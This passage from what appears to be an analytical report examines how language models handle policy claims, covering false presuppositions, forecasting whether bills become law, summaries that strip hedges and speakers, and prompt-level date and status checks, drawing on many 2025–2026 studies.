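### Questions that treat a proposal as law

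The user can also be an unreliable source. A user who asks "How will the new ban affect exporters?" takes for granted that a ban exists ("the new ban") and that it will apply ("will"). If the ban is only a bill, the question rests on an untrue assumption, called a false presupposition.

Models can easily miss such claims because the user is asking about something else. Even the reply "It won't affect them much" implies that there is a ban. A model can give a competent account of tariffs, licences and lost sales under a law that doesn't exist.

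Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how often models challenge false assumptions. For each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, they wrote or collected questions that assumed the claim with increasing force. The table applies their five levels to an invented export ban.

| Level | Example |
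|---|---|
| Neutral | Has the government banned exports of this chip? |
| Mild presupposition | I think the government has banned exports of this chip. Is that right? |
| Clear presupposition | Given the official notices, how will the new ban affect exporters? |
| Writing request | Write a briefing on how the new ban affects exporters. |
| Writing demand | Write a briefing on the new ban and cite the official sources that confirm it. |

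The researchers compared six models with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum. Another model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. Even with reasoning, models failed to challenge 26 to 42% of false claims, averaged over the five levels, and 37 to 70% of those in writing demands. Much policy work resembles the last two rows of the table, where someone asks for a memo and the assumption is part of the assignment.

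Reasoning also made neutral answers rarer. A neutral answer was correct for test claims that were partly true and partly false. GPT-OSS 20B gave one 25.7% of the time without reasoning and 7.9% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 18.5% to 5.0%. Two Qwen models improved slightly, but from a very low base. A claim about a proposed ban is more like these mixed claims than a plain falsehood, because the bill exists but the ban is not law. If the same pattern holds for such claims, reasoning would make models less likely to point out that distinction, although the study did not include pending laws as a category.

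In a sample of 240 responses that supported false claims, the researchers found that 57% expressed uncertainty in their reasoning. Someone who reads only the finished briefing may never see that doubt. About 12% of the failures included invented evidence, and nearly all of these were responses to writing requests and demands.

The right reply to the exporter depends on what information the model has or can find. If it has information showing that the ban is still a bill, it should state this first and then describe what the bill would do if enacted. If the ban might be newer than the model's training data and the model can't search, denying that the ban exists would risk date confusion. The model can instead reply that it has no record of the ban, ask which measure the exporter means, and give an answer that applies only if the measure is in force.

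### Naming the prompt as the source

When a claim is newer than the model's training and comes with a document, the model can report it and say where it came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, provide some evidence that models do this without special training. They put false statements in a section of the prompt labelled as facts, then gave the model questions and tasks that depended on them. Some statements contradicted common knowledge, while others described invented events after the model's cutoff, which its prior knowledge could not contradict.

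The unmodified model, Qwen3-8B, rarely adopted a statement as its own knowledge. When it went along with one, it usually named the prompt as the source. In one set of trials, it went along with the statement in 30% of responses, and in 8% of all responses it did so without mentioning the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger counted these attributions as failures because they wanted a model for safety tests that would treat the statements as true. Readers of policy analysis, however, need the attribution. The result still calls for some caution because Qwen3-8B is a small model and the label "facts" may have drawn attention to where the statements came from. The researchers also counted mentions of the prompt in either the response or the reasoning, so the source could be missing from the part a user reads.

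Attribution is sound because it states only what the model has evidence for. "Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed" is true whether the chance of a real agreement is 43% or 90%. Attribution also lets readers judge the claim by what they know about the speaker, which may include information the model lacks. If three briefings all name Bessent, a reader can see that they rest on one statement and count it once. If China later publishes a text, the analyst knows which sentence to revise.

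A summary of the Shenzhen claim could read: "US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this." A model that had only Bessent's interview should leave out the second sentence, because it could not know what the written statements included.

Attribution can also be too cautious. If every sentence begins with "according to the document", readers can't tell a signed statute from a press release. "Illinois says it has enacted SB 315" makes a settled fact sound disputed. Once a model has seen the official record of the signing, it should state plainly that Illinois has enacted the law.

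## How models estimate whether a future policy will happen

A model can estimate the chance that a bill will pass next year, but it should not report that estimate as a fact. Nobody knows yet whether the bill will pass, so even a perfectly reliable source can't settle the question.

### What false certainty costs

Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of becoming law, and a summary says the state "will" require audits. If "will" means 100%, the expected Brier score, meaning the average over many such bills, is worse than for a summary that gives the true chance:

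Saying "will": 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (1 − 0)² = 0.30  
Saying 70%: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

Answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than "will" scores here. "Will" is the better answer only when the true chance is above 75%.

More generally, if the true chance is p and the stated chance is q:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second term is the squared error in the stated chance, so small errors add little. If the true chance is 70%, saying 75% adds 0.0025, while saying "will", which counts as 100%, adds 0.09. An analyst therefore needn't worry much about choosing between 70% and 75%, as long as the summary gives one of them.

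Most policies also have to get through several steps. If a bill has an 80% chance of clearing committee, then 80% in each chamber and 80% with the governor, its chance of becoming law is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

A bill can be likely to fail even when each step it must pass is likely to succeed. This is easier to miss when the chances are given in words instead of numbers. The American intelligence standard defines "likely" as 55 to 80%, so the chance that four "likely" steps all succeed could be anywhere from 9 to 41%.

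Each 80% has to be the chance of clearing that step once the bill has reached it. If the governor's chance of signing is estimated from the start, it already allows for the bill dying earlier, and using it here would count the same risks twice. The forecast also needs updating as the bill advances, to 51% after committee, 64% after the first chamber and 80% after the second.

### Forecasting with only the evidence of the time

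*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models forecast when they can't look up the answer. It used 345 questions whose outcomes were already known, 97 from the prediction market Polymarket and 248 from news articles. Politics was the largest category, with 88 questions. Each question had a pretend forecast date, normally halfway between the question's opening and its resolution, and the model could search only articles from before that date.

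The main comparison used 120 of the questions and six models, under six conditions. In some conditions, the model also had to draw a graph of dated events showing how each might cause the next. The Brier scores below are rough averages of the published results for each model, weighted by the number of questions. They exclude questions whose answer was a quantity or a date.

| What the model could use | Accuracy | Brier score |
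|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 58.7% | 0.24 |
| Memory and a causal graph | 56.6% | 0.25 |
| Search up to the forecast date | 68.8% | 0.20 |
| Search and a causal graph | 64.4% | 0.22 |
| Search and a causal graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 0.19 |
| Live web search, after the event | 88.8% | 0.10 |

When the models relied on memory alone, their probabilities were hardly better than answering 50% every time. At the same forecast date, search helped more than anything else the researchers tried. The graphs didn't improve accuracy, but they make a model's reasoning easier to inspect.

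Chi and colleagues published no calibration curve, so readers can't tell how often the models' 80% forecasts came true. The scores do show some overconfidence, though. Search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.4% to 59.3% but worsened its Brier score from 0.258 to 0.273, so the model must have been too sure of the answers it got wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash is a more extreme case. With live web search, it answered 88.0% of questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.115. A forecaster who states every answer as certain gets a Brier score equal to their error rate, here 0.12, so the model must have been close to doing that. The researchers also reported a log score, the average logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, which penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. Higher is better, and always saying 50% scores −0.69. Gemini scored −1.77 with search, well below the −0.93 it scored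 from memory, when it answered only 65.7% of questions correctly.

The study also came close to measuring how often a model records a prediction as an event. After each question resolved, a model built a timeline of the events behind the outcome, and paid human checkers reviewed 492 of the entries. They could reject an entry as "PredictionNotEvent" if it described a forecast instead of something that had happened. The published summary has no figure for this label. It lists 336 accepted entries, 43 left unresolved and 113 rejected because the source didn't support the event (60), the date was wrong (27) or the entry was fabricated (26). The raw labels would show whether the checkers never needed the prediction label in this batch or the researchers counted those cases under another heading.

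### Remembering instead of forecasting

Tests of forecasting on past events are vulnerable to leakage, which means the model may remember the outcome from its training data instead of predicting it. Limiting the search tool to old articles doesn't prevent this, and telling the model to ignore later events may not either.

Chi and colleagues dealt with leakage by dropping every question that had opened before a model's knowledge cutoff. This removed 65 of the 120 questions for GPT-5.4, whose cutoff was August 2025. Its accuracy from memory fell from 69.2% on the full set to 52.7% on the remaining 55, so it had answered about 83% of the dropped questions correctly. For GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023, only two questions were removed, and its accuracy barely changed.

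Remembered answers may not explain all of GPT-5.4's drop. Most of the benchmark's questions resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, after that cutoff. For many of the questions the filter removed, the model's training data may therefore have covered how events were developing but not how they ended, and a forecaster is supposed to use that kind of information. The questions that opened earlier may also have been easier. The filter is still the safer choice, but it leaves each model with a different set of questions, so GPT-5.4's 52.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's 66.7% on 108 questions don't show which model forecasts better.

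Leakage can also come through search, when a page has an old date but newer text. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, discusses a system that scored 0.108 on past questions, slightly better than the median of 0.111 for a group of top human forecasters. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. Even that small share could account for a lead of 0.003, because a single leaked page can reveal an answer. The review concludes that neither leakage nor chance has been ruled out in such claims of parity.

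### Forecasting whether AI policies are adopted

The most direct evidence on policy comes from *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which asked models whether AI policies from several jurisdictions would be adopted. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of adopted policies and the share of failed policies that a model predicts correctly. This measure matters because few bills pass. Of 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, 14 had become law, so a model that always predicted failure would be right about 97% of the time but would score only 0.50 on balanced accuracy.

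| What the forecast used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The jurisdiction only, with no language model | 0.86 |
| A description of the policy | 0.80 |
| The description and earlier events | 0.89 |
| The title only, US bills | 0.51 to 0.55 |

A model that read about a policy did worse than a simple rule based on where the policy came from. It did slightly better than the rule when it was also given events from before the proposal. An analyst may therefore learn more about a bill's chances from news about its political background, such as a scandal or court ruling that prompted it, than from its provisions.

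Even these scores may be too high. Le and colleagues removed phrases such as "signed into law" from the descriptions, but they acknowledge that the descriptions still revealed the outcome for most US bills. Given only the titles, which don't reveal the outcome, three models scored close to chance. Titles contain very little information, so the models' real ability probably lies between the two sets of scores.

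The researchers chose an old version of GPT-3.5 as their main forecaster because its declared training cutoff, September 2021, came before any of the test policies. But when they asked it directly about six outcomes from 2023 or later, it gave the correct answer for four, which suggests that a declared cutoff is weak protection against leakage.

### Live tests against human forecasters

A live test avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") and ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions. The Pros' forecasts stay hidden so that the bots can't copy them. Metaculus then compares a team of the ten best bots with the team of Pros, usually taking the median of each team's forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did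 better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result. The Pros' lead was not statistically significant in either 2026 tournament, but that doesn't prove the teams are equal. The spring results, from 99 shared questions, were consistent with anything from a Pro lead of about 5 points to a bot lead of about 2.

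The questions covered politics, elections, law, business, science and sport, but Metaculus gives no separate score for policy. It does give scores by question type. In the spring, the bots were ahead on numerical questions (3.47) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), and most questions about bills are yes-or-no. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

Another live benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, had projected in an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that AI would catch up in about November 2026. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

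Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone and without updating them. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus as showing the Pros ahead "by a large margin" in every tournament, but the 2026 results contradict that.

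A more serious problem for policy work is that half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters could see the market price when they answered. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that copying this price would score 70.9, on a scale where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own basic models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying the price, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters and the top AI system, made by Cassi AI, came closest.

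Good Judgment describes a similar result from a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system matched the market and, according to its explanations, had relied heavily on market trackers. Models can't do this for most state bills, because few have a market.

### Whether the forecasts are good enough to use

These forecasts can be worth using even if AI doesn't beat the best humans. Few policy teams have ten professional forecasters, so the realistic alternative is often an analyst's guess or an unqualified statement that the policy will happen. A system that comes close to the Pros in live tests should be better than either. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) says he now thinks the best models are close to the best humans on social and political questions, a year after writing that they couldn't match them. He works with an AI forecasting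 company, but the live results support his view.

The best results come from specialised systems, though, and an analyst who asks a chatbot for a probability isn't using one. In the spring tournament, Metaculus also entered 65 simpler bots, each giving one model a news search and a standard prompt. None reached the top ten, and only one made the top twenty. Its model was GPT-5.1, and stronger ones have come out since. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust the result using past performance, and cap their probabilities so that they never forecast 0% or 100%. The cap limits the damage from the kind of certainty that ruined Gemini 3 Flash's log score. Combining more bots doesn't always help. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

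An analyst can copy some of the steps in the standard Metaculus prompt. The bot has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, then give extra weight to the status quo. For a newly introduced bill in Congress, the status quo is that it doesn't become law, and the record of 14 in 558 is a sensible starting point. The estimate should rise if the bill has powerful sponsors or has already cleared a committee.

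The tournaments also covered short periods. The spring questions resolved within about five months, while a company planning for the Illinois audit duty needs to know whether the duty will survive until January 2028. Each tournament question came with exact rules for deciding the answer, but analysts have to write these rules for their own questions. For example, an analyst could replace "Will Congress act on AI?" with "Will a bill that displaces state AI laws be signed by 31 December 2027?"

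Le and colleagues recorded 68 forecasts for policies that were still pending, and they plan to score them after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. This should provide better evidence on legislation, since nobody knew the outcomes when the models made their forecasts and leakage therefore can't explain a good score.

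## How summaries lose the source's qualifications

An analyst who finds the right document and reads its status correctly can still leave that status out of the summary. Phrases such as "if adopted", "officials expect" and "in a pilot" are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them, but cutting them makes the claim stronger than the one in the source.

### Five ways to strengthen a claim

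This invented paragraph contains several qualifications:

> If adopted, new reporting rules would require developers of the largest AI models to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The minister said that voluntary reporting had failed. In a pilot last year, four of six developers sent their reports late. Officials expect that the rules may halve the number of late reports.

| Change | Wording in the source | Wording in the summary |
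|---|---|---|
| Dropping a hedge | Officials expect that the rules may halve the number of late reports. | Officials expect the rules to halve the number of late reports. |
| Dropping the speaker | The minister said that voluntary reporting had failed. | Voluntary reporting has failed. |
| Changing the tense | New reporting rules would, if adopted, require... | New reporting rules require... |
| Widening the scope | In a pilot last year, four of six developers sent their reports late. | AI developers send their reports late. |
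| Merging a proposal with its expected effect | The rules would require reports within 72 hours. Officials expect that they may halve late reports. | By requiring reports within 72 hours, the rules halve the number of late reports. |

A summary with several of these changes might read: "New rules require AI developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, halving the number of late reports. Voluntary reporting has failed." Both figures come from the source, so a checker who looked only for invented facts would approve the summary. But nobody has adopted the rules, and the halving is an estimate.

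An accurate summary is only nine words longer: "Proposed rules would make developers of the largest AI models report serious incidents within 72 hours. Officials think this may halve late reports, and the minister says voluntary reporting has failed."

Changing the tense makes the rules seem closer to being in force than they are. Merging the proposal with its effect does too, because saying that rules halve something implies they have already started. The other changes make the case for the rules seem stronger than it is, which matters to anyone deciding whether to support them.

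The word "may" needs care in legal text, where it often grants a power instead of expressing doubt. The software used in *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of American environmental rules, sometimes read sentences beginning "EPA may publish" as imposing duties on companies, when they gave the agency a choice. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), a language model turned a permission to close a complaint into an obligation, but the error didn't recur with later prompts.

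### Summaries of scientific research

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

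Two coders marked a text as "generalized" if its conclusions had at least one of three features:

- a generic, meaning a statement about a whole category without a number or a word like "many", such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to act

A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed. The table shows what share of the medical abstracts, and what share of their summaries, had a generalized conclusion.

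| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Most models overgeneralized more when instructed not to introduce any inaccuracies. Across all models, this instruction nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that it may backfire in the same way as telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. The instruction also didn't mention tense or scope, which could explain why the summaries didn't improve, but not why they got worse.

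For the full articles, the researchers also had summaries by experts from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts generalized about as often as the original articles. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not the same as probability. If 30% of the experts' summaries had generalized, the ratio would imply this for the models:

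Experts' odds: 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43  
Models' odds: 0.43 × 4.85 ≈ 2.08  
Models' share: 2.08 / (1 + 2.08) ≈ 68%

That is a little over twice as many summaries, still a large difference. But the experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalized more.

The coding counts changes in wording, some much more serious than others. DeepSeek changed "bariatric surgery... was associated with" fewer cancers to "is associated with", which would mislead few readers. Llama 3.3 called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people, when the trial had compared two weekly doses with a placebo over 26 weeks. Both count as generalizations, so the percentages don't show how often a summary would mislead a reader.

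### Results on later models

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested later models on a related problem, whether a rewritten text expresses the same certainty as the original. They used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each original or its rewrite was more confident. Its judgments were closer to the average human opinion than a typical person's were, but the 129 people in the comparison often disagreed with one another.

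The table gives results for the largest model tested from each of three companies, on rewriting a scientific finding for The New York Times.

| Model | Certainty changed | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, so not all models tend to overstate. Most changes were also slight. In the main test of five mostly smaller models, counting only clear differences reduced the rate on this task to between 4% and 16%.

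Those five models also summarized and paraphrased 500 academic abstracts. They changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims and strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. This test is closer to ordinary summarizing, but the researchers haven't yet checked the scoring method for whole documents against human judgments.

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present". For the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came with the first rewrite. Policy text is often rewritten repeatedly too, from a bill to a law firm's alert to a briefing to a slide.

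The two studies conflict on whether lowering temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's wording is, can help. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to 0, which reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased changes in certainty, mostly by making claims stronger. The studies tested different models and measured different things, but an analyst can't rely on a temperature of 0 to fix the problem.

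Research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, can also overstate their sources when they combine many documents. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted the main conclusions from reports by seven systems. Other models gathered evidence for and against each conclusion from the documents the report cited, and a judge model scored how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence. The judge rated about a quarter of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions as materially too strong, compared with about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85 to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. These rates may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's objections.

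One recurring error was to combine findings that no source had tested together. In policy work, an agent might read that audits find faults and that fixing faults prevents accidents, then conclude that audits prevent accidents. Both findings could have good citations even if nobody had measured accidents after audits.

### When the speaker disappears

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three tools that journalists use to question large sets of documents: ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's files. The test used 300 documents on the proposed American ban of TikTok, including 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. Each tool answered five questions using different numbers of these documents. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases.

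Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Each tool gave at most 15 answers, so some of that difference could be due to chance. One author did all the coding, and the researchers describe the findings as directional.

The tools erred mainly by turning attributed claims into universal statements, and rarely by inventing names or numbers. A senator's opinion at a hearing, for example, became an undisputed fact about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes the tools kept a hedge but dropped the speaker, writing that something "is seen as" a threat without saying who sees it that way. Dropping the attribution from Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks would likewise turn it into a plain statement that the United States and China had agreed.

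The tools also added interpretation. They described articles as written for a general audience and court filings as intended for lawyers, although nothing in the documents supported this. In a more serious case, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that was not in the source it cited. A reader who checks only names, dates and figures would miss all of these errors.

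### Working from abstracts and snippets

A model may also omit qualifications because it never saw them. Many journal articles are behind paywalls, so a model may have only the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) examined whether relying on abstracts could be misleading. He had GPT-OSS 120B read 14,149 full articles from eight journals and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion each claimed the main result.

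In six journals covering subjects such as agronomy, electronics and healthcare, the claims were weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, the claims were similarly strong in all three sections. A model that had only the abstract could therefore be too confident about findings in many technical fields.

Thelwall didn't test any summaries, so this remains an inference. One model gave all the ratings, and it rated the three sections in a single answer, so one rating may have influenced another. He didn't compare the ratings with human ones either, because he wanted to know how a model would interpret the text.

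Like abstracts, press releases and executive summaries for policy documents can leave out conditions, as California's signing notice for SB 53 did.

Research agents often cite pages they haven't opened. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest of its citations, Luna relied on search snippets, typically under 600 characters long. When the researchers gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of conclusions that were materially too strong fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone helped much less.

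### Why models strengthen claims

Pressure to be brief explains part of the problem. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the original. But even in rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models made about half of the findings sound more certain when rewriting them as news.

Shortening a text may also remove some kinds of hedges more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that shortening transcripts mainly removed conversational hedges and left formal ones. If the same is true of policy material, a summary of a committee hearing would be more likely to drop a witness's "I think" than a summary of a bill would be to drop "if adopted".

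A second explanation is that training rewards decisive answers because people prefer them. After a model has learned to imitate examples, developers often train it further on people's choices between answers. If people choose the more confident answer, the model learns to write that way. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which models came to favour confident wording after this stage, and people's choices penalized answers that expressed uncertainty. None of these studies tested whether this also causes overstatement in summaries. Comparing the same model's summaries before and after this stage would give more direct evidence.

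Models may also copy the habits of human writers. Belem and colleagues applied their measure to real news reports on the same scientific findings and found that 24% changed the stated certainty, compared with 44 to 75% for the five models in the main test. Human habits could therefore account for some of the problem, but probably not all of it. The researchers also checked whether models strengthened claims they already treated as true and found no meaningful link.

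Models must lose some hedges when they write, because trouble understanding them doesn't fully explain the problem. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models on 1,200 medical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". Given a simple request to summarize or simplify, the models turned about two in five of the findings they kept into definite statements. That figure includes findings the doctor had firmly ruled out, so it isn't an exact rate for uncertain ones. But when the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Flash short passages and asked how certain each finding was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time.

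### When hedges mislead

Hedging every claim would also be an error, as is attributing every sentence. "Illinois may have enacted a law that could require audits" understates a settled fact, and a company that relied on that wording might not prepare for the audits.

A summary of SB 53 that included every definition and exception would be nearly as long as the statute, which would defeat its purpose. Most policy readers need to know a measure's status, when it takes effect, whom it covers and who is making any disputed claim. A summary can usually leave out other qualifications.

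When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the original's meaning and certainty and not to invent anything, the share of news rewrites with changed certainty fell from 64% to 42%. Across their tests, the models became about as likely to strengthen certainty as to weaken it. These errors roughly cancel out in an average, which can therefore hide how often rewrites change the original's certainty.

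### How far this applies to policy

The newsroom findings should apply best to policy, because nearly half the documents were legal and many of the rest were news reports about policy. Leaving out who made a claim is the same error whether the reader is a journalist or a policy analyst.

Models can also widen the scope of policy text when they rewrite it. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) describes a case where a model rewrote a news report on an Arizona abortion law and changed the wording of which abnormalities the law covered. Models given the new version then misinterpreted the law. This is only one example, but a summary that changes "developers of the largest AI models" to "AI developers" could similarly mislead thousands of small firms.

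Some evidence also suggests that models confuse proposals with their effects. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) studied models that turn scientific papers into briefs for policymakers. In examples that experts reviewed, models added causal claims and numbers that weren't in the papers. A brief on the invented reporting rules could similarly say that they had reduced late reports when this was only hoped for.

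The rates at which models change a claim's certainty are harder to apply to policy. In the main test by Belem and colleagues, the rates were 38 to 75% for scientific sentences but 13 to 38% for X-ray reports. The researchers suggest that models may replace general scientific claims with familiar wording from training, which they can't do as easily for one patient's scan. If so, a bill that repeats duties from existing law would again be at greater risk than an unusual one.

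The position of a qualification may matter too. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries matched the beginning of a text slightly better than the middle or end. The difference was small, but it could matter for bills, which often put their effective dates and funding conditions last.

The findings on tense apply least to proposed policy. Peters and Chin-Yee counted changes from past to present, such as "reduced" becoming "reduces", which broadens a claim about a real result. When a summary changes "would require" to "requires", it describes a duty that doesn't exist. None of these studies counted that change, so their percentages don't measure how often it happens. Even a low rate would matter, because a company could spend money complying with a rule that nobody has adopted.

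## Checks built into the prompt and the document search

Most organisations that use language models can't retrain them. They can still change a model's instructions, choose which documents it receives, and run its answer through a program before anyone reads it.

### Telling a model the date and the limits of its knowledge

The easiest step is to put today's date in the prompt, although a model given the date can still use the wrong tense. The prompt should also include instructions for handling claims newer than the model's training data.

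Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The prompt gives the current date and puts the model's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of June 2026. It says that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that "it can't verify without search", and it has the model suggest a web search. For example, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May and the governor signed it in July. Without search, a model that follows the instruction could report the vote but not whether the bill became law.

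That rule suits claims without good evidence. If a developer knows about an event after the cutoff, it can put the facts in the prompt. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks these prompts, quotes a notice from Claude Opus 5's prompt. According to the notice, Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Claude should confirm these events, which it knows "only from this notice", and check for newer information when it can search.

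Notices like this fix one event at a time. Willison explains that Anthropic's prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which had a later knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that each published prompt is one version, used in some chats with web search off, and that updates to these prompts don't apply to the company's developer interface. A company that builds a policy tool on that interface has to write its own instructions.

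Researchers sometimes want a model to ignore what it knows after a certain date, for example to test its forecasts on old bills. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests two additions to a plain instruction to ignore later knowledge. In "self-recall", the model first restates its pretend cutoff. In "question-recall", it first lists a few relevant facts from before that date, with their years.

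In the hardest questions, a later event mattered only through its consequences. With the plain instruction, GPT-4o answered 51% of these as someone at the earlier date should have. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut that to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts. With self-recall followed by question-recall, GPT-4o answered 66% correctly. The same combination raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 72% to about 90% on simpler questions about whether a historical event had ever occurred.

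Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o failed on a third of the harder questions, so these prompts can't rule out leakage in forecasting tests. They are also unsuitable for ordinary policy work. The correct answer in the historical test was "No", meaning that the event never occurred, but a model that said this about a recent law would be showing date confusion.

### A status record for one bill

A model given only instructions has to work out a bill's status itself. An analyst can instead store the status as data and have a program check each draft against it. Here is a small record for SB 315.

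| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| As of | 6 December 2026 |
| Passed by the legislature | 29 May 2026 |
| Signed | 6 or 7 July 2026 (law firms disagree) |
| Disclosure and whistleblower duties begin | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework and audit duties begin | 1 January 2028 |
| Replaced on | No replacement found |
| Sources | Law firms' alerts; official bill record still to check |

The program works out the status of each duty from the dates:

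Before signing: proposed, or passed but unsigned  
From signing until the duty's start date: enacted, not in force  
From the start date until any replacement date: in force

The model writes its draft and, in a separate output, lists the status and start date that each sentence gives for a duty. The program rejects any sentence that doesn't match.

| Draft sentence | Separate output | Program's decision |
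|---|---|---|
| Illinois requires annual audits of large AI developers. | Audit duty: in force | Refuse. The duty is enacted but not in force. |
| Illinois will require annual audits from January 2027. | Audit duty: starts 1 January 2027 | Refuse. It starts on 1 January 2028. |
| Illinois has enacted an audit duty that begins in 2028. | Audit duty: enacted, starts 2028 | Accept. |

The second refusal depends on the record having a start date for each duty, not only one for the whole act.

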